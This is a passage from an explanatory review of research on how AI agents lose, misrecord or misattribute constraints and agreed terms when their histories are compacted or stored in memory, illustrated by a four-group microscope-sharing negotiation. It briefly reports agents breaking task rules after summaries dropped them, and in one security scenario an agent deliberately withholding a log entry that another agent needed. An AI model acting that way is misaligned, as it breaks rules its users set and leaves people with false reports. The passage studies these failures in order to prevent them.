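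Emphatic wording helped somewhat. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9 per cent of plainly worded constraints on the tool-use histories, 22 per cent of those that began "This is an important constraint", and 24 per cent when the wording also specified that the constraint applied for the rest of the session. Repetition also helped, mostly over the first ten mentions and little after about thirty. The kind of instruction mattered less than one might expect. Rules about procedure, such as always searching the web before answering, generally did worst, and preferences such as metric units tended to do best. With public-weight models, the highest average retention for any kind of instruction was 36 per cent.

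Losing a constraint also changed what models did. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between two responses, one of which complied with the constraint. On tool-use histories, it chose the compliant response 46 per cent of the time when it had never received the constraint, and 61 per cent of the time when it worked from a summary made with the Pi prompt. When the researchers added the constraint directly after the summary, compliance reached 98 per cent. They measure how much of the possible benefit survives compaction as

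(compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint added back − compliance without it),

which here is (61 − 46) ÷ (98 − 46), or roughly 28 per cent.

The same model complied only 65 per cent of the time when it had the uncompacted history, with the constraint in the first message. So a longer context window alone would not solve the problem. A short summary followed by the exact constraint worked far better than 100,000 tokens that included the constraint.

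### Summaries of summaries

Salle and colleagues studied what happens when an agent repeatedly compacts its history. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, and has to write its own version. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the program, do not use the internet, and produce an original implementation. At each compaction, the software running the agent replaces the whole history with a summary, so the rules remain in context only if the summary restates them. The summarising prompt explicitly tells the model to include constraints that should persist.

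On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which rules were missing. When one of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand, most disagreements were over rules that the model had counted as kept and the researcher as missing, so the true losses are probably somewhat larger.

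In the first result, an average of 0.92 rules out of three disappear, so about 69 per cent survive. If every summary kept 69 per cent of what remained, the share left after n summaries would be 0.69 to the power n, but the first result may not justify assuming a constant rate.

| Summary | Rules still stated | Predicted at constant 69% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 36% | 2.6% |
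| 15th | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 12% | under 0.01% |

The prediction is far too low, mainly because the average mixes rules with very different chances of survival. Suppose half of all rules have a 97 per cent chance of surviving each summary and the other half have a 41 per cent chance. The first summary would keep 69 per cent of all rules, as observed. By the tenth, the second group would be gone, but 74 per cent of the first group would remain, or 37 per cent of all rules.

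In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never left out all three. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73, and 80 per cent of its summaries contained none of the rules. Once a rule is in a summary, it may be more likely to survive later ones if it is under a heading that the next summary copies.

The mix of models also changes as the number of summaries grows. At the lowest compaction threshold in the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. Few of Claude's runs can have reached a thirtieth summary, so the late averages come mostly from the two models that lose the most. Part of the apparent rise in losses therefore comes from this change in mix. The averages don't describe what happens to a rule in any single agent,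 so predicting how long T4 will last with North's agent requires measuring North's model.

Compacting more often, while the history is still short, may not help either. If each compaction kept 90 per cent of the remaining constraints, ten compactions of 10,000 tokens would leave 35 per cent. In tests by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 per cent in a single compaction of 100,000 tokens. Frequent compaction would help only if terms that survive the first few summaries become more likely to survive later ones.

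### Why one study found 17 per cent and another 81

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them, or 75.5 per cent according to a second, stricter judge. These figures are not directly comparable with the 17 per cent that Wang's team found, because the two teams counted different things.

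More than a third of the 269 constraints describe a feature the user wanted, such as a warning that should appear under some condition. Wang and colleagues would not count most of these as side constraints, because they are part of the task. The summaries lost only 6 per cent of them. They lost 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 37 per cent of scope exclusions, which state what the agent must leave alone. The summaries therefore kept about 64 per cent of the instructions most like Wang's constraints.

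The models differed as well. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, while most of the summarisers behind the 17 per cent were smaller models with public weights. GPT-5.4-mini's average of 50 per cent is much closer to 64 per cent. The judges also applied different standards. In the coding sessions, a constraint counted as preserved if the summary "clearly implies" it, while Wang's judge counted it only if the summary stated it as an instruction.

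Wang's team also collected 126 constraints that real programmers had written in descriptions of software faults, along with records of agents working on those faults. No summariser the team tried kept more than 28.6 per cent of these constraints, so the rest of the gap can't be put down to Wang's artificial material. But these constraints all came in the first message, about 100,000 tokens before the summary, whereas users in the coding sessions could give instructions throughout. Comparing the two sets of real constraints therefore can't separate the effect of the model from that of position, and neither 17 nor 81 is a good forecast for a negotiation.

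### Enough to continue

Salle and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and constraints are often needed only to continue it correctly. An agent can't build a warning message without knowing that the user wants one, but it can easily keep working without knowing that it was supposed to stop for review.

The benchmark scores fit this idea. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the software compacted their histories at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although the lower threshold meant several times as many summaries. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Its score on ProgramBench stayed roughly flat, even though most of its summaries contained none of the rules.

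A score that ignores the rules can't show that they have disappeared. When the researchers instead gave zero to every run that broke a rule, the average score fell as the number of compactions rose, from 0.03 below the task's mean in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. But those runs were also the longest, which gave the agent more time to break a rule.

A serious alternative to the hypothesis is that feature requests survive because they come up often, not because the agent needs them. Agents and users keep returning to a feature as they design, write and test it, while the user may say "don't touch the database" only once. Wang found in experiments that repetition alone improves retention. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to compare necessary and unnecessary instructions that appear equally often and in the same places.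 Preferences such as metric units also count against the simple form of the hypothesis, because they survive well even though no agent needs them to continue.

Both explanations lead to the same prediction for the microscope. T1, the split of the costs, will come up whenever there is a quote or invoice, and an agent needs it to make a payment. T2 is in the booking calendar, where an agent can look it up even if the summary omits it. T3 is more likely to be lost, because a summary can record that West pays 10 per cent and leave out the delivery date on which the payment depends. T4 is the most likely to be lost, because it is a prohibition, nobody has reason to repeat it, and an agent can run the calendar for months without it.

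Agents don't always break a rule that is missing from a summary. In ProgramBench runs with no breach before the first compaction, Salle and colleagues found that agents went on to break 0.6 per cent of the rules that a summary had dropped and 0.3 per cent of those it had kept, counting afresh after each compaction. In the coding sessions, agents broke 29 per cent of the dropped constraints that came up again and 19 per cent of the kept ones. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction.

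The inbox experiment showed a much larger effect, 37 per cent against 8, probably because the missing instruction prohibited what the agent was likely to do next. Losing T4 would do no harm until an outside company asked to borrow the microscope.

### Would training produce better summaries?

Developers have begun to train models to write summaries for their own later use. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The model writes a summary whenever its context window is nearly full, then continues from that summary. The summaries receive the same reward as the other steps, based only on whether the model solved the task. The team set no separate reward for good summaries because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details turn out to be useful.

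The method works for programming. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with public weights, improved from 59.8 to 66.4 per cent on a set of real software faults and from 21.3 to 26.2 per cent on a test of command-line work. Its summaries became longer and more detailed. The method has also been used in training the larger GLM-5.2.

There is little reason to expect the method to protect a term like T4. If an agent solves the task while ignoring a rule, it receives full reward, and so does the summary that omitted the rule. Training of this kind therefore favours keeping what the agent needs to continue the task. A developer could withhold reward from runs that break a rule, but that signal would be weak. On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases, so a model that left a rule out of its summary would lose its reward about once in 170 times.

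*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a reward for summaries that keep the model's behaviour close to what it would be with the full history, regardless of whether the task succeeds. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, once with the summary and once with the full history, and the summary is penalised for the difference between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The method also trains the model's actions after compaction to resemble those it would take with the full history. On a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the combination beat training on task reward alone by 4.6 points on a web research test and 4.3 points on software faults. By itself, the reward for summaries lowered the first score by 1.5 points and raised the second by 1.1.

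This is a more promising way to preserve T4. If North's agent would refuse to lend the microscope with all 400 messages available, a summary that leads it to agree would lose reward, even if the loan had no effect on the task. But the comparison only covers the period up to the next compaction. If no company asks for a loan in that time, the model may behave the same with or without T4, in which case omitting it wouldn't reduce the reward.

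The model's behaviour with the full history can also be a poor target for training a summariser. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7 per cent of the time when a constraint appeared at the start of a full history, and 44.5 per cent when there was no constraint. A summary could reproduce this behaviour perfectly and still leave the constraint out. Jiang and colleagues also keep the original task instruction outside the summary, which protects rules given at the start but not terms that the parties agree on later. Both training papers evaluate their methods mainly by task scores, so whether either method helps retain constraints remains untested.

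### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that told the model to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly. On chat histories, retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most of the constraints still disappeared.

Another option is to save the complete history. Salle and colleagues had the software write it to a file before each compaction and include the file's location in the summary. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The team did not test whether the file helped agents keep to their rules. It probably wouldn't help much, since an agent that has lost T4 has no particular reason to search the file for it before answering a loan request.

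The most successful method in these studies records lasting instructions separately instead of relying on the summariser to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of the user's messages as it arrived and decide whether it contained an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several messages later. If so, the model added the instruction to a list, in one sentence with a short quotation as evidence. The software placed the whole list after every summary.

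The list contained 90 per cent of the planted constraints in chat, 94 per cent in tool use and 95 per cent in research. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, and neither the agent nor the summariser needed retraining.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the planted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which marks them as lasting. The retention score also counts only the constraints the small model found, so a list could score well even if it contained entries no user intended.

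The extractor would need changes before it could serve four negotiating groups. It takes instructions only from the user, North's director, but the groups created T4 together when everyone agreed to East's condition. The extractor would therefore have to recognise an agreement that no single message contains. It also adds entries without removing old ones, so if South validly exchanged its Tuesdays for Wednesdays, the list would contain both days.

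## How do the parties' records of one agreement come to differ?

A summary can mention every term of an agreement and still get some of them wrong. Suppose each of the four agents in the microscope negotiation compacts the 400-message conversation into a summary, and each summary contains one error. During the negotiation, South's agent proposed that the groups split repair costs equally. North's and West's agents agreed, but East's never answered. Later, in message 250, all four groups validly moved South from Tuesdays to Wednesdays.

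| Whose record | Entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South | The groups split repair costs equally | East never accepted the proposal |
| East | West pays 10 per cent | West pays only if the microscope arrives by 1 March |
| North | Lending to outsiders needs South's consent | It needs East's consent |
| West | South has the microscope on Tuesdays | The groups moved South to Wednesdays |

All four entries are plausible, and an agent has no reason to doubt its own. The differences may go unnoticed until a repair bill arrives or a delivery is late. Then two honest agents will quote different records, and each will think the other is going back on its word.

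### Plans and guesses in the summary

Some of these errors start with the summarising prompt. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 such prompts from the official code and documentation of agent systems. Of these, 21 call for decisions or next steps, with 18 covering the decisions made and 17 the remaining work. To list the remaining work, the summarising model has to work out what should still be done, so the summary mixes the model's own reasoning with facts from the history.

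Min and Chen measured how much of a summary has no source. They ran OpenClaw's summariser three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which an agent does errands across simulated apps. This produced 26,881 summary entries. A second model, Jev, judged whether the apps' output or the previous summary supported each entry.

| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
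| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

Many of these entries are harmless. The user's instruction doesn't count as a source, because the agent still has it word for word, so an entry that only repeats the instruction counts as unsupported. Jev also errs towards finding no source. In a sample of 298 decisions and to-dos, 90.6 per cent of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent of the supported ones.

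Wrong summary entries can still ruin a task. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a particular summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no source, 3 contradicted the apps' output and 4 had a source. Because nine of the 35 runs came from one scenario, the failures can also be counted by kind, once per scenario. On that count, the agent was following an entry in 15 of 19 cases.

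In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summariser turned this into a to-do to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. East's record of T3 likewise keeps the main obligation but drops the words that limit it.

The agent in these tests followed the faulty entry even though it had the user's original instruction in its context window throughout. A correct copy of T3 may therefore not protect West if the agent also has a summary with a simpler, wrong version.

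### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes unsupported entries from the summary before the agent receives it. The software splits the summary into entries and retrieves the passages of app output most relevant to each. Jev then estimates the probability that an entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats this at every compaction because the summariser keeps producing new unsupported entries. Each summary had about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, and only a fifth of these reappeared in the next one.

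The main measure was the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. Besides AppWorld, the researchers used OfficeBench, which tests work with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Test and model | Original summaries | Pruned summaries | No compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
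| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Pruning helped in every case and cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. But the choice of judge mattered. When the summarising model judged its own entries, results in three of the four cases were worse than with no pruning.

The method would need a different test for negotiations, because three of the four faulty microscope entries have a source. South's agent proposed equal repair costs, West's agent offered 10 per cent, and South once had Tuesdays. A judge would have to check who accepted each term, on what condition, and whether the parties have changed it since. Min and Chen have not tested their method on conversations in which people's messages are a source. Pruning can also delete good entries. In their sample of decisions and to-dos, Jev recognised only 64.2 per cent of the supported entries, so a negotiator could lose genuine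 terms.

### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary differently, using the agent's own next steps. Normally an agent waits for the summary and continues from it, so its later behaviour can't be used to find what the summary got wrong. In Slipstream, the agent continues from the full history while the summariser works. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps in web research or four in programming.

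A judging model then compares the summary with those steps to check whether the summary contains the facts the agent used and supports the same plan. If the summary scores below 7 out of 10, the software repairs it using the judge's diagnosis.

In one of the team's examples of the kind of error this can catch, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere. An agent with the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, which doesn't fit that instruction.

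Slipstream raised the success rate by 1.3 to 8.8 points in all 12 combinations of model, task and compaction threshold, and cut running time by 11 to 40 per cent. On programming tasks, running the summariser in parallel without the judge saved time but left accuracy about the same, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check.

Chen and colleagues attributed about 90 per cent of failures to omission, whereas Min and Chen traced most failures to something the summary contained. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Min and Chen kept the user's instruction outside the summary, where the summariser couldn't lose it. A dropped condition can also be counted either as an omission or as a false statement in the summary. For example, East's record of T3 omits the delivery date, so it misstates what West owes.

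Checking a few steps ahead catches errors that affect the current work. If North's agent is paying invoices when it compacts, its next steps may reveal a mistake in T1 but will probably not involve lending, so the entry that names South instead of East would pass the check and cause trouble months later.

### Who said it, and about whom

North's error could easily arise from a message in which one party's agent reports what another party wants. If South's agent writes, "East wants a say in any loan," software that attributes each request to the sender will record that South wants a say.

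Owolabi (2026) found this kind of mistake in memory systems that extract facts from conversations. *SocialMemBench* tests these systems on 43 invented social groups of 4 to 30 members. On questions about who had said or thought something, four open-source memory systems scored between 25 and 46 per cent. Storing the messages word for word and retrieving the relevant ones scored 82 per cent. Extracting facts but filing each one under the person it concerned scored 78 per cent.

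Owolabi used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, to answer the questions because a stronger one might compensate for poor storage by reasoning. Stronger models did not close the overall gap between the memory systems and the word-for-word messages.

OpenClaw's current prompt partly addresses attribution. It tells the summariser to preserve who was responsible for each decision or disagreement, if the messages carry a sender label, and never to attribute either to someone else. That should keep the summariser from attributing East's objection to West, but the prompt doesn't separately require it to record who must consent to a loan. A newer system, *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), keeps the original messages alongside separate records for each person and for the group.

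Recording who disagreed also matters. Owolabi built a version that stored dissent explicitly, and it scored 70 per cent on questions about group decisions, compared with 57 to 62 per cent for the four existing systems. For the repair costs, a record needs to show that North, South and West agreed and East did not answer, because "the group agreed" would imply that East consented.

### Old versions that survive

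West's record still assigns Tuesdays to South, and tests suggest that memory systems are especially bad at keeping track of changed decisions. For *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated workplace conversations totalling 120,000 messages, in which teams sometimes reverse a decision. No system correctly answered more than 27.1 per cent of the questions about changed decisions. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a simpler retrieval system had answered incorrectly.

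One system, Mem0, scored 4.7 per cent because it added new statements without removing obsolete ones. Hindsight, the best system overall at 46.0 per cent, scored only 17.8 per cent on changed decisions. It combines notes from several messages, which Yang and colleagues say makes old decisions hard to replace. West's agent could therefore have both days in its record, or a single combined note with the wrong day.

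An agent's stored record can lead it to get a changed rule wrong even when the model understands the change. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash about workplace rules that had changed during a simulated year. It answered every question correctly when given the full history, but scored between 78 and 91 per cent when it used one of four memory systems instead. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, scored only 43 per cent even with the full history, so keeping the original messages helps only if the model can use them.

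### Knowing that the others know

Even if all four records are correct, the groups may not be able to rely on each other. If West's agent doesn't know whether the others have recorded the 1 March deadline, it has reason to hold back its money, since the others might refuse to return it after a late delivery.

The parties need what philosophers and psychologists call common ground. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines this as what everyone in a conversation accepts, believes the others accept, believes the others believe is accepted, and so on. Singh considers these further levels of mutual belief fragile. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, in their 1991 chapter *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people manage without checking each level. One person presents something, and the other shows they have understood it, such as by saying "okay" or giving a suitable reply.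 They continue until they believe they understand each other well enough for their present purpose, so a lunch date needs less confirmation than the condition on a payment.

Clark and Brennan also point out that people who communicate in writing can reread earlier messages. Compaction can take this advantage away from an agent without the other parties noticing. North's agent may acknowledge T4 in message 113 and lose the term when it compacts at message 300. East still has the acknowledgement and will reasonably assume that North still has the term.

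Language models are poor at tracking who knows what. On Owolabi's questions about what one group member knew about another, the four memory systems scored between 5 and 10 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 31 per cent when given the whole conversation. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports that some models that process images and text overestimate common ground when the two sides of a dialogue have different information. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to ask for confirmation.

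Software can also track common ground from outside the conversation. *TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the speech, gestures and gaze of people working together to list the propositions raised and the group's position on each. Negotiating agents have no gestures or gaze, so a similar system would have to rely on their messages.

Agents can check that they agree by comparing records before they act. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. In one run, a buyer's agent listed the terms it was about to file, "so our two copies reconcile line by line", including a 12-month term, a commitment of $7,900 a month and a 12 per cent discount. The seller's agent confirmed them, and the buyer's agent recalculated the figures itself before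 filing.

The messaging protocol didn't require this, and other agents didn't do it. In one run, an analyst's agent named the right compromised computer in its written explanation but entered a different one in the form's official field. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to identify kinds of failure, not measure how common they are, so they give no general rate for mismatched records.

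### Private side conversations

Four agents can talk privately in ten different groups, six of two agents and four of three. These private conversations can make the agents' records of an agreement differ even if every agent remembers perfectly.

Suppose East's agent privately consents to a one-week loan, and North's agent lends the microscope to an outside company. North has complied with T4, and nobody has broken, lost or misrecorded any term. But South and West have no record of East's consent, only of the lending rule, so when they find the microscope gone, they will think North has broken the agreement.

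A side conversation can also lead an agent to record an agreement that the group never made. If North's and East's agents privately discuss lending the microscope every August, and North's agent summarises all its conversations together, its record may show the idea as something all four groups decided.

Models do worse when the information they need is spread across more conversations. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 54.5 per cent on questions about one group chat to 33.6 per cent for two and 19.7 per cent for three, though questions about several chats may also need more reasoning steps, which could explain part of the drop. On multi-step questions about a person's work, Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.5 per cent with the full history and 88.4 per cent when the researchers supplied only the relevant messages, so most of its difficulty was in finding and connecting those messages.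 Better methods may already help. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026) tested six methods on the same set of questions, and the best answered 74.7 per cent of the multi-step ones, while the others each answered less than 4 per cent.

In Hu's test, the model or memory system had access to every chat. A negotiating agent doesn't have that access, and its owner may forbid it to disclose what it has learned privately. In one security scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues, the agent in charge of an incident withheld a log entry that the forensic agent needed. Both agents filed valid reports, but the reports disagreed about the cause. Comparing them would reveal the disagreement, but not that one agent had deliberately withheld the evidence that would settle it.

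### The odds that four records agree

Suppose every summary keeps each term with a probability of 0.81, the share of constraints that survived a compaction in the coding sessions described earlier. If each term survives or disappears independently, one record keeps all four terms with a probability of

0.81⁴ = 0.43.

Four separate records contain 16 entries between them, so the probability that all four are complete is

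0.81¹⁶ = 0.034.

So one shared record would be complete 43 per cent of the time, but four separate records would all be complete only 3.4 per cent of the time. This is one argument for having the parties work from a single draft.

Separate records also have an advantage, because the four agents could almost always recover missing terms by comparing their records. The probability that a term disappears from all four is only 0.19⁴, or about 0.0013, so the chance that every term survives in at least one record is 99.5 per cent.

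Assuming independence is unrealistic, though, because the agents summarise the same 400 messages and may use the same model and prompt. T4 comes up only once, in message 112, so every record is at risk of omitting it. Such shared causes make it more likely that all the records are complete, but also that they all lack the same term.

| Assumption | All four records complete | Every term in at least one record |
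|---|---|---|
| Every entry independent | 3.4% | 99.5% |
| Four identical records, terms independent | 43% | 43% |
| All terms survive or disappear together everywhere | 81% | 81% |

The terms are also unlikely to have the same chance of appearing in a record. If the probabilities were 0.99 for T1, 0.95 for T2, 0.75 for T3 and 0.55 for T4, the average would still be 0.81, but one record would be complete only 39 per cent of the time, and four independent records would all be complete only 2.3 per cent of the time. Unequal probabilities lower the chance that all four records are complete, while correlation between the records raises it.

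These figures measure only whether a term is present. Its wording can still be wrong, and several records can contain the same mistake. In one of Min and Chen's tasks, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The user wanted the meditation entry changed to "no", but the summariser recorded a decision to leave the line out. It made this error in all three runs, two of which failed.

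If four agents run on the same model and it makes a mistake in recording a term, their records may all contain the same error. Comparing the records would then only make the agents more confident in them. To find the error, someone would have to check the records against the original messages.

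## Who may cancel or change a promise made in a shared chat?

Four agents' records can agree with each other and with the original messages, yet still be wrong about what the groups owe. Suppose South's agent writes in message 300, "We can forget the rule about outside loans," and nobody replies. All four agents then mark T4 as cancelled. They have read the message correctly, but the groups owed T4 to East, so South could not cancel it.

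The same problem arises when a whole team shares one AI assistant. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to book a meeting room called Maple once an agenda is final. The assistant promises to do so. Later a colleague, Bob, tells it not to book the room. Under the rule the researchers propose, Bob's message counts only if Alice has named him to decide on this request, or if the operator (the organisation running the assistant) has a policy that authorises him. Otherwise only Alice can release the assistant. In symbols, the people with standing over a commitment c are

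St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c},

where y is the creditor and π is the operator's policy. Standing depends on both the person and the promise, so Bob may have it over the room and lack it over the next thing Alice asks for.

### Why the creditor decides

Many philosophers think promises exist because people need to know what others will do. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, objects that a prediction can provide the same information without creating the same obligation. Suppose you would enjoy a party only if one guest stayed away, and that guest tells you a doctor expects them to be ill in bed that day. If the doctor is wrong, the guest is still free to come, though perhaps they should warn you. If the guest had promised to stay away, a warning might not be enough.

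Owens concludes that a promise gives the other person authority, which people often want for its own sake. If I promise you a lift home, you decide whether I have to drive you. I can't decide for you that you should walk, even if walking would do you good. Taylor (2013), reviewing Owens's later book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, notes that this explains why the person who receives a promise must be able to release the person who made it. Taylor suspects that ordinary social practices could explain some other features of obligations equally well.

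According to Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, the person to whom a promise is owed has the authority to insist on it, waive it, ask for an apology if it is broken, and forgive the breach. Other people can object to the breach but can't do these things on that person's behalf. Similarly, in civil law only the injured party can decide whether to sue. Darwall also notes that law, custom and even games can contain relations with this structure. An office can therefore adopt the creditor rule without settling whether an AI system can have moral obligations.

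The part of the rule about the operator's policy comes from Singh. In Singh's scheme, either the creditor or the group can release a debtor, and the group can adopt "release policies" that set the conditions for a release in advance.

The debtor can also cancel some obligations. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that when romantic partners agree to be faithful, either can end the obligation by telling the other, although cheating before then would still be a wrong. An assistant could make a similar commitment by offering to hold a room "unless I tell you otherwise". The rule for Alice's room applies to an ordinary promise, from which the assistant can't release itself.

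### The last speaker and the higher rank

Simpler rules for an agent, such as obeying whoever spoke last or whoever is most senior, are each right often enough to look sensible. In the table, Carol is Alice's manager, but the operator has given her no special authority.

| Message to the assistant | Creditor rule | Last speaker wins | Higher rank wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | Drop | Drop | Drop |
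| Bob cancels, and Alice has named him to decide | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Bob cancels on his own initiative | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Carol cancels | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Alice cancels, then Bob says to go ahead after all | Drop | Keep | Drop |

When Bob says "go ahead after all," he is trying to undo Alice's cancellation, so he needs the same standing he would need to cancel. If Bob wants the room for himself, he can ask for it, but then the assistant is making him a new promise.

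Some messages offer evidence about a promise without trying to release the assistant from it. If Bob writes that Alice told him she no longer needs the room, the assistant should ask Alice. Anyone can report that Maple is closed on Friday, even someone who can't cancel the booking, but the assistant should check the claim before giving up on the booking.

### Should a manager be able to overrule?

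Carol should arguably be able to overrule Alice because Alice made the request as an employee, using the company's assistant and money. If Alice is on holiday and an order is no longer needed, the company may reasonably want Carol to stop it. In Singh's account, a group can set its own release policies, so Carol has standing if the company's policy grants that authority. Wei and colleagues accept that the question has no single right answer without a policy, and when there is none, they don't score how models respond to a manager's direct cancellations or hints.

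There are good reasons not to let every manager cancel the promise by default. Alice could then rely on it only as long as every manager agreed with her. Carol can also forbid the booking while leaving the assistant's promise in place. The assistant then doesn't book the room, but on Darwall's view Alice can still ask for an explanation. An assistant that records the promise as released has less reason to tell her anything. A sensible policy would list the kinds of request a manager may cancel and require the assistant to tell whoever made a request that it has been cancelled.

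None of this helps South's agent with T4, since the four groups have no common manager.

Research on assistants with several users has mostly ranked the users by authority. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. When requests conflicted, the model had to follow the higher-ranked user and the company's overall objective. In one example, the chief executive orders a halt to new model development, while an engineer asks the assistant to continue and to post updates on a personal blog.

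The best of the 26 models, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 97.3 out of 100 for selecting the right requests. But conflict between requests made models worse at carrying them out. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent with compatible requests to 86.8 per cent with conflicting ones, and Claude-Haiku-4.5's fell from 86 to 62 per cent.

A ranking can settle which of two instructions to follow, but not who may cancel a particular promise. Suppose the assistant has promised Alice a room and a sales report, and she names Bob to decide on the room but not the report. Bob can now cancel her request for the room but not her request for the report, and no single ranking of Alice and Bob produces both results. More levels wouldn't help. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts with up to 12 levels of privilege, but each level still belongs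 to an instruction, regardless of which promise that instruction would cancel.

Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter" and don't recommend it for real use. They would base authority on ownership, delegation and consent, which is close to the creditor rule. They also tested whether models could ignore job titles by giving the most junior title the most authority and explaining that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of four models did as well as before, while Claude-Sonnet-4.5 fell from 70.3 to 63.6 per cent.

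### Testing six models

Wei and colleagues tested the creditor rule in a simulated company chat. In each episode, a team member asks the assistant to do a task once a condition holds, and the researchers insert the assistant's promise, using the same wording in every experimental condition. Other staff chat and ask small questions. In most episodes, someone then cancels the request. One or twenty steps later, an automatic notice says the condition holds, and the assistant either does the task or doesn't. The assistant can look up facts and write to the creditor, who gives a truthful scripted reply.

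In half the episodes, the assistant's instructions included a one-paragraph policy on cancelling promises. The policy allows only the requester or a delegate they name to cancel, and gives managers no automatic authority. The assistant must check with the requester if anyone else tries to cancel, and must tell the requester when a delegate cancels.

The 1,440 episodes cover every combination of 15 situations, two policy conditions, two waiting times, eight kinds of promise and three wordings. The researchers used two kinds of promise to tune their prompts and report results for the other six. That leaves 36 episodes per model for each situation and policy condition, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

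They measured two errors. In this section, wrongful execution means carrying out a promise after the creditor or a delegate has released it. Wrongful release means dropping a promise on the word of someone with no authority over it, without asking the creditor. An episode counts as fully correct only if the assistant also tells the creditor whenever it acts on a delegate's cancellation or on a true claim that the action is impossible. Each pair of figures gives the percentage without the policy, then with it.

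| Model | Wrongful execution | Wrongful release | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 32 → 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 36 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 25 → 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 29 → 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 35 → 63 |
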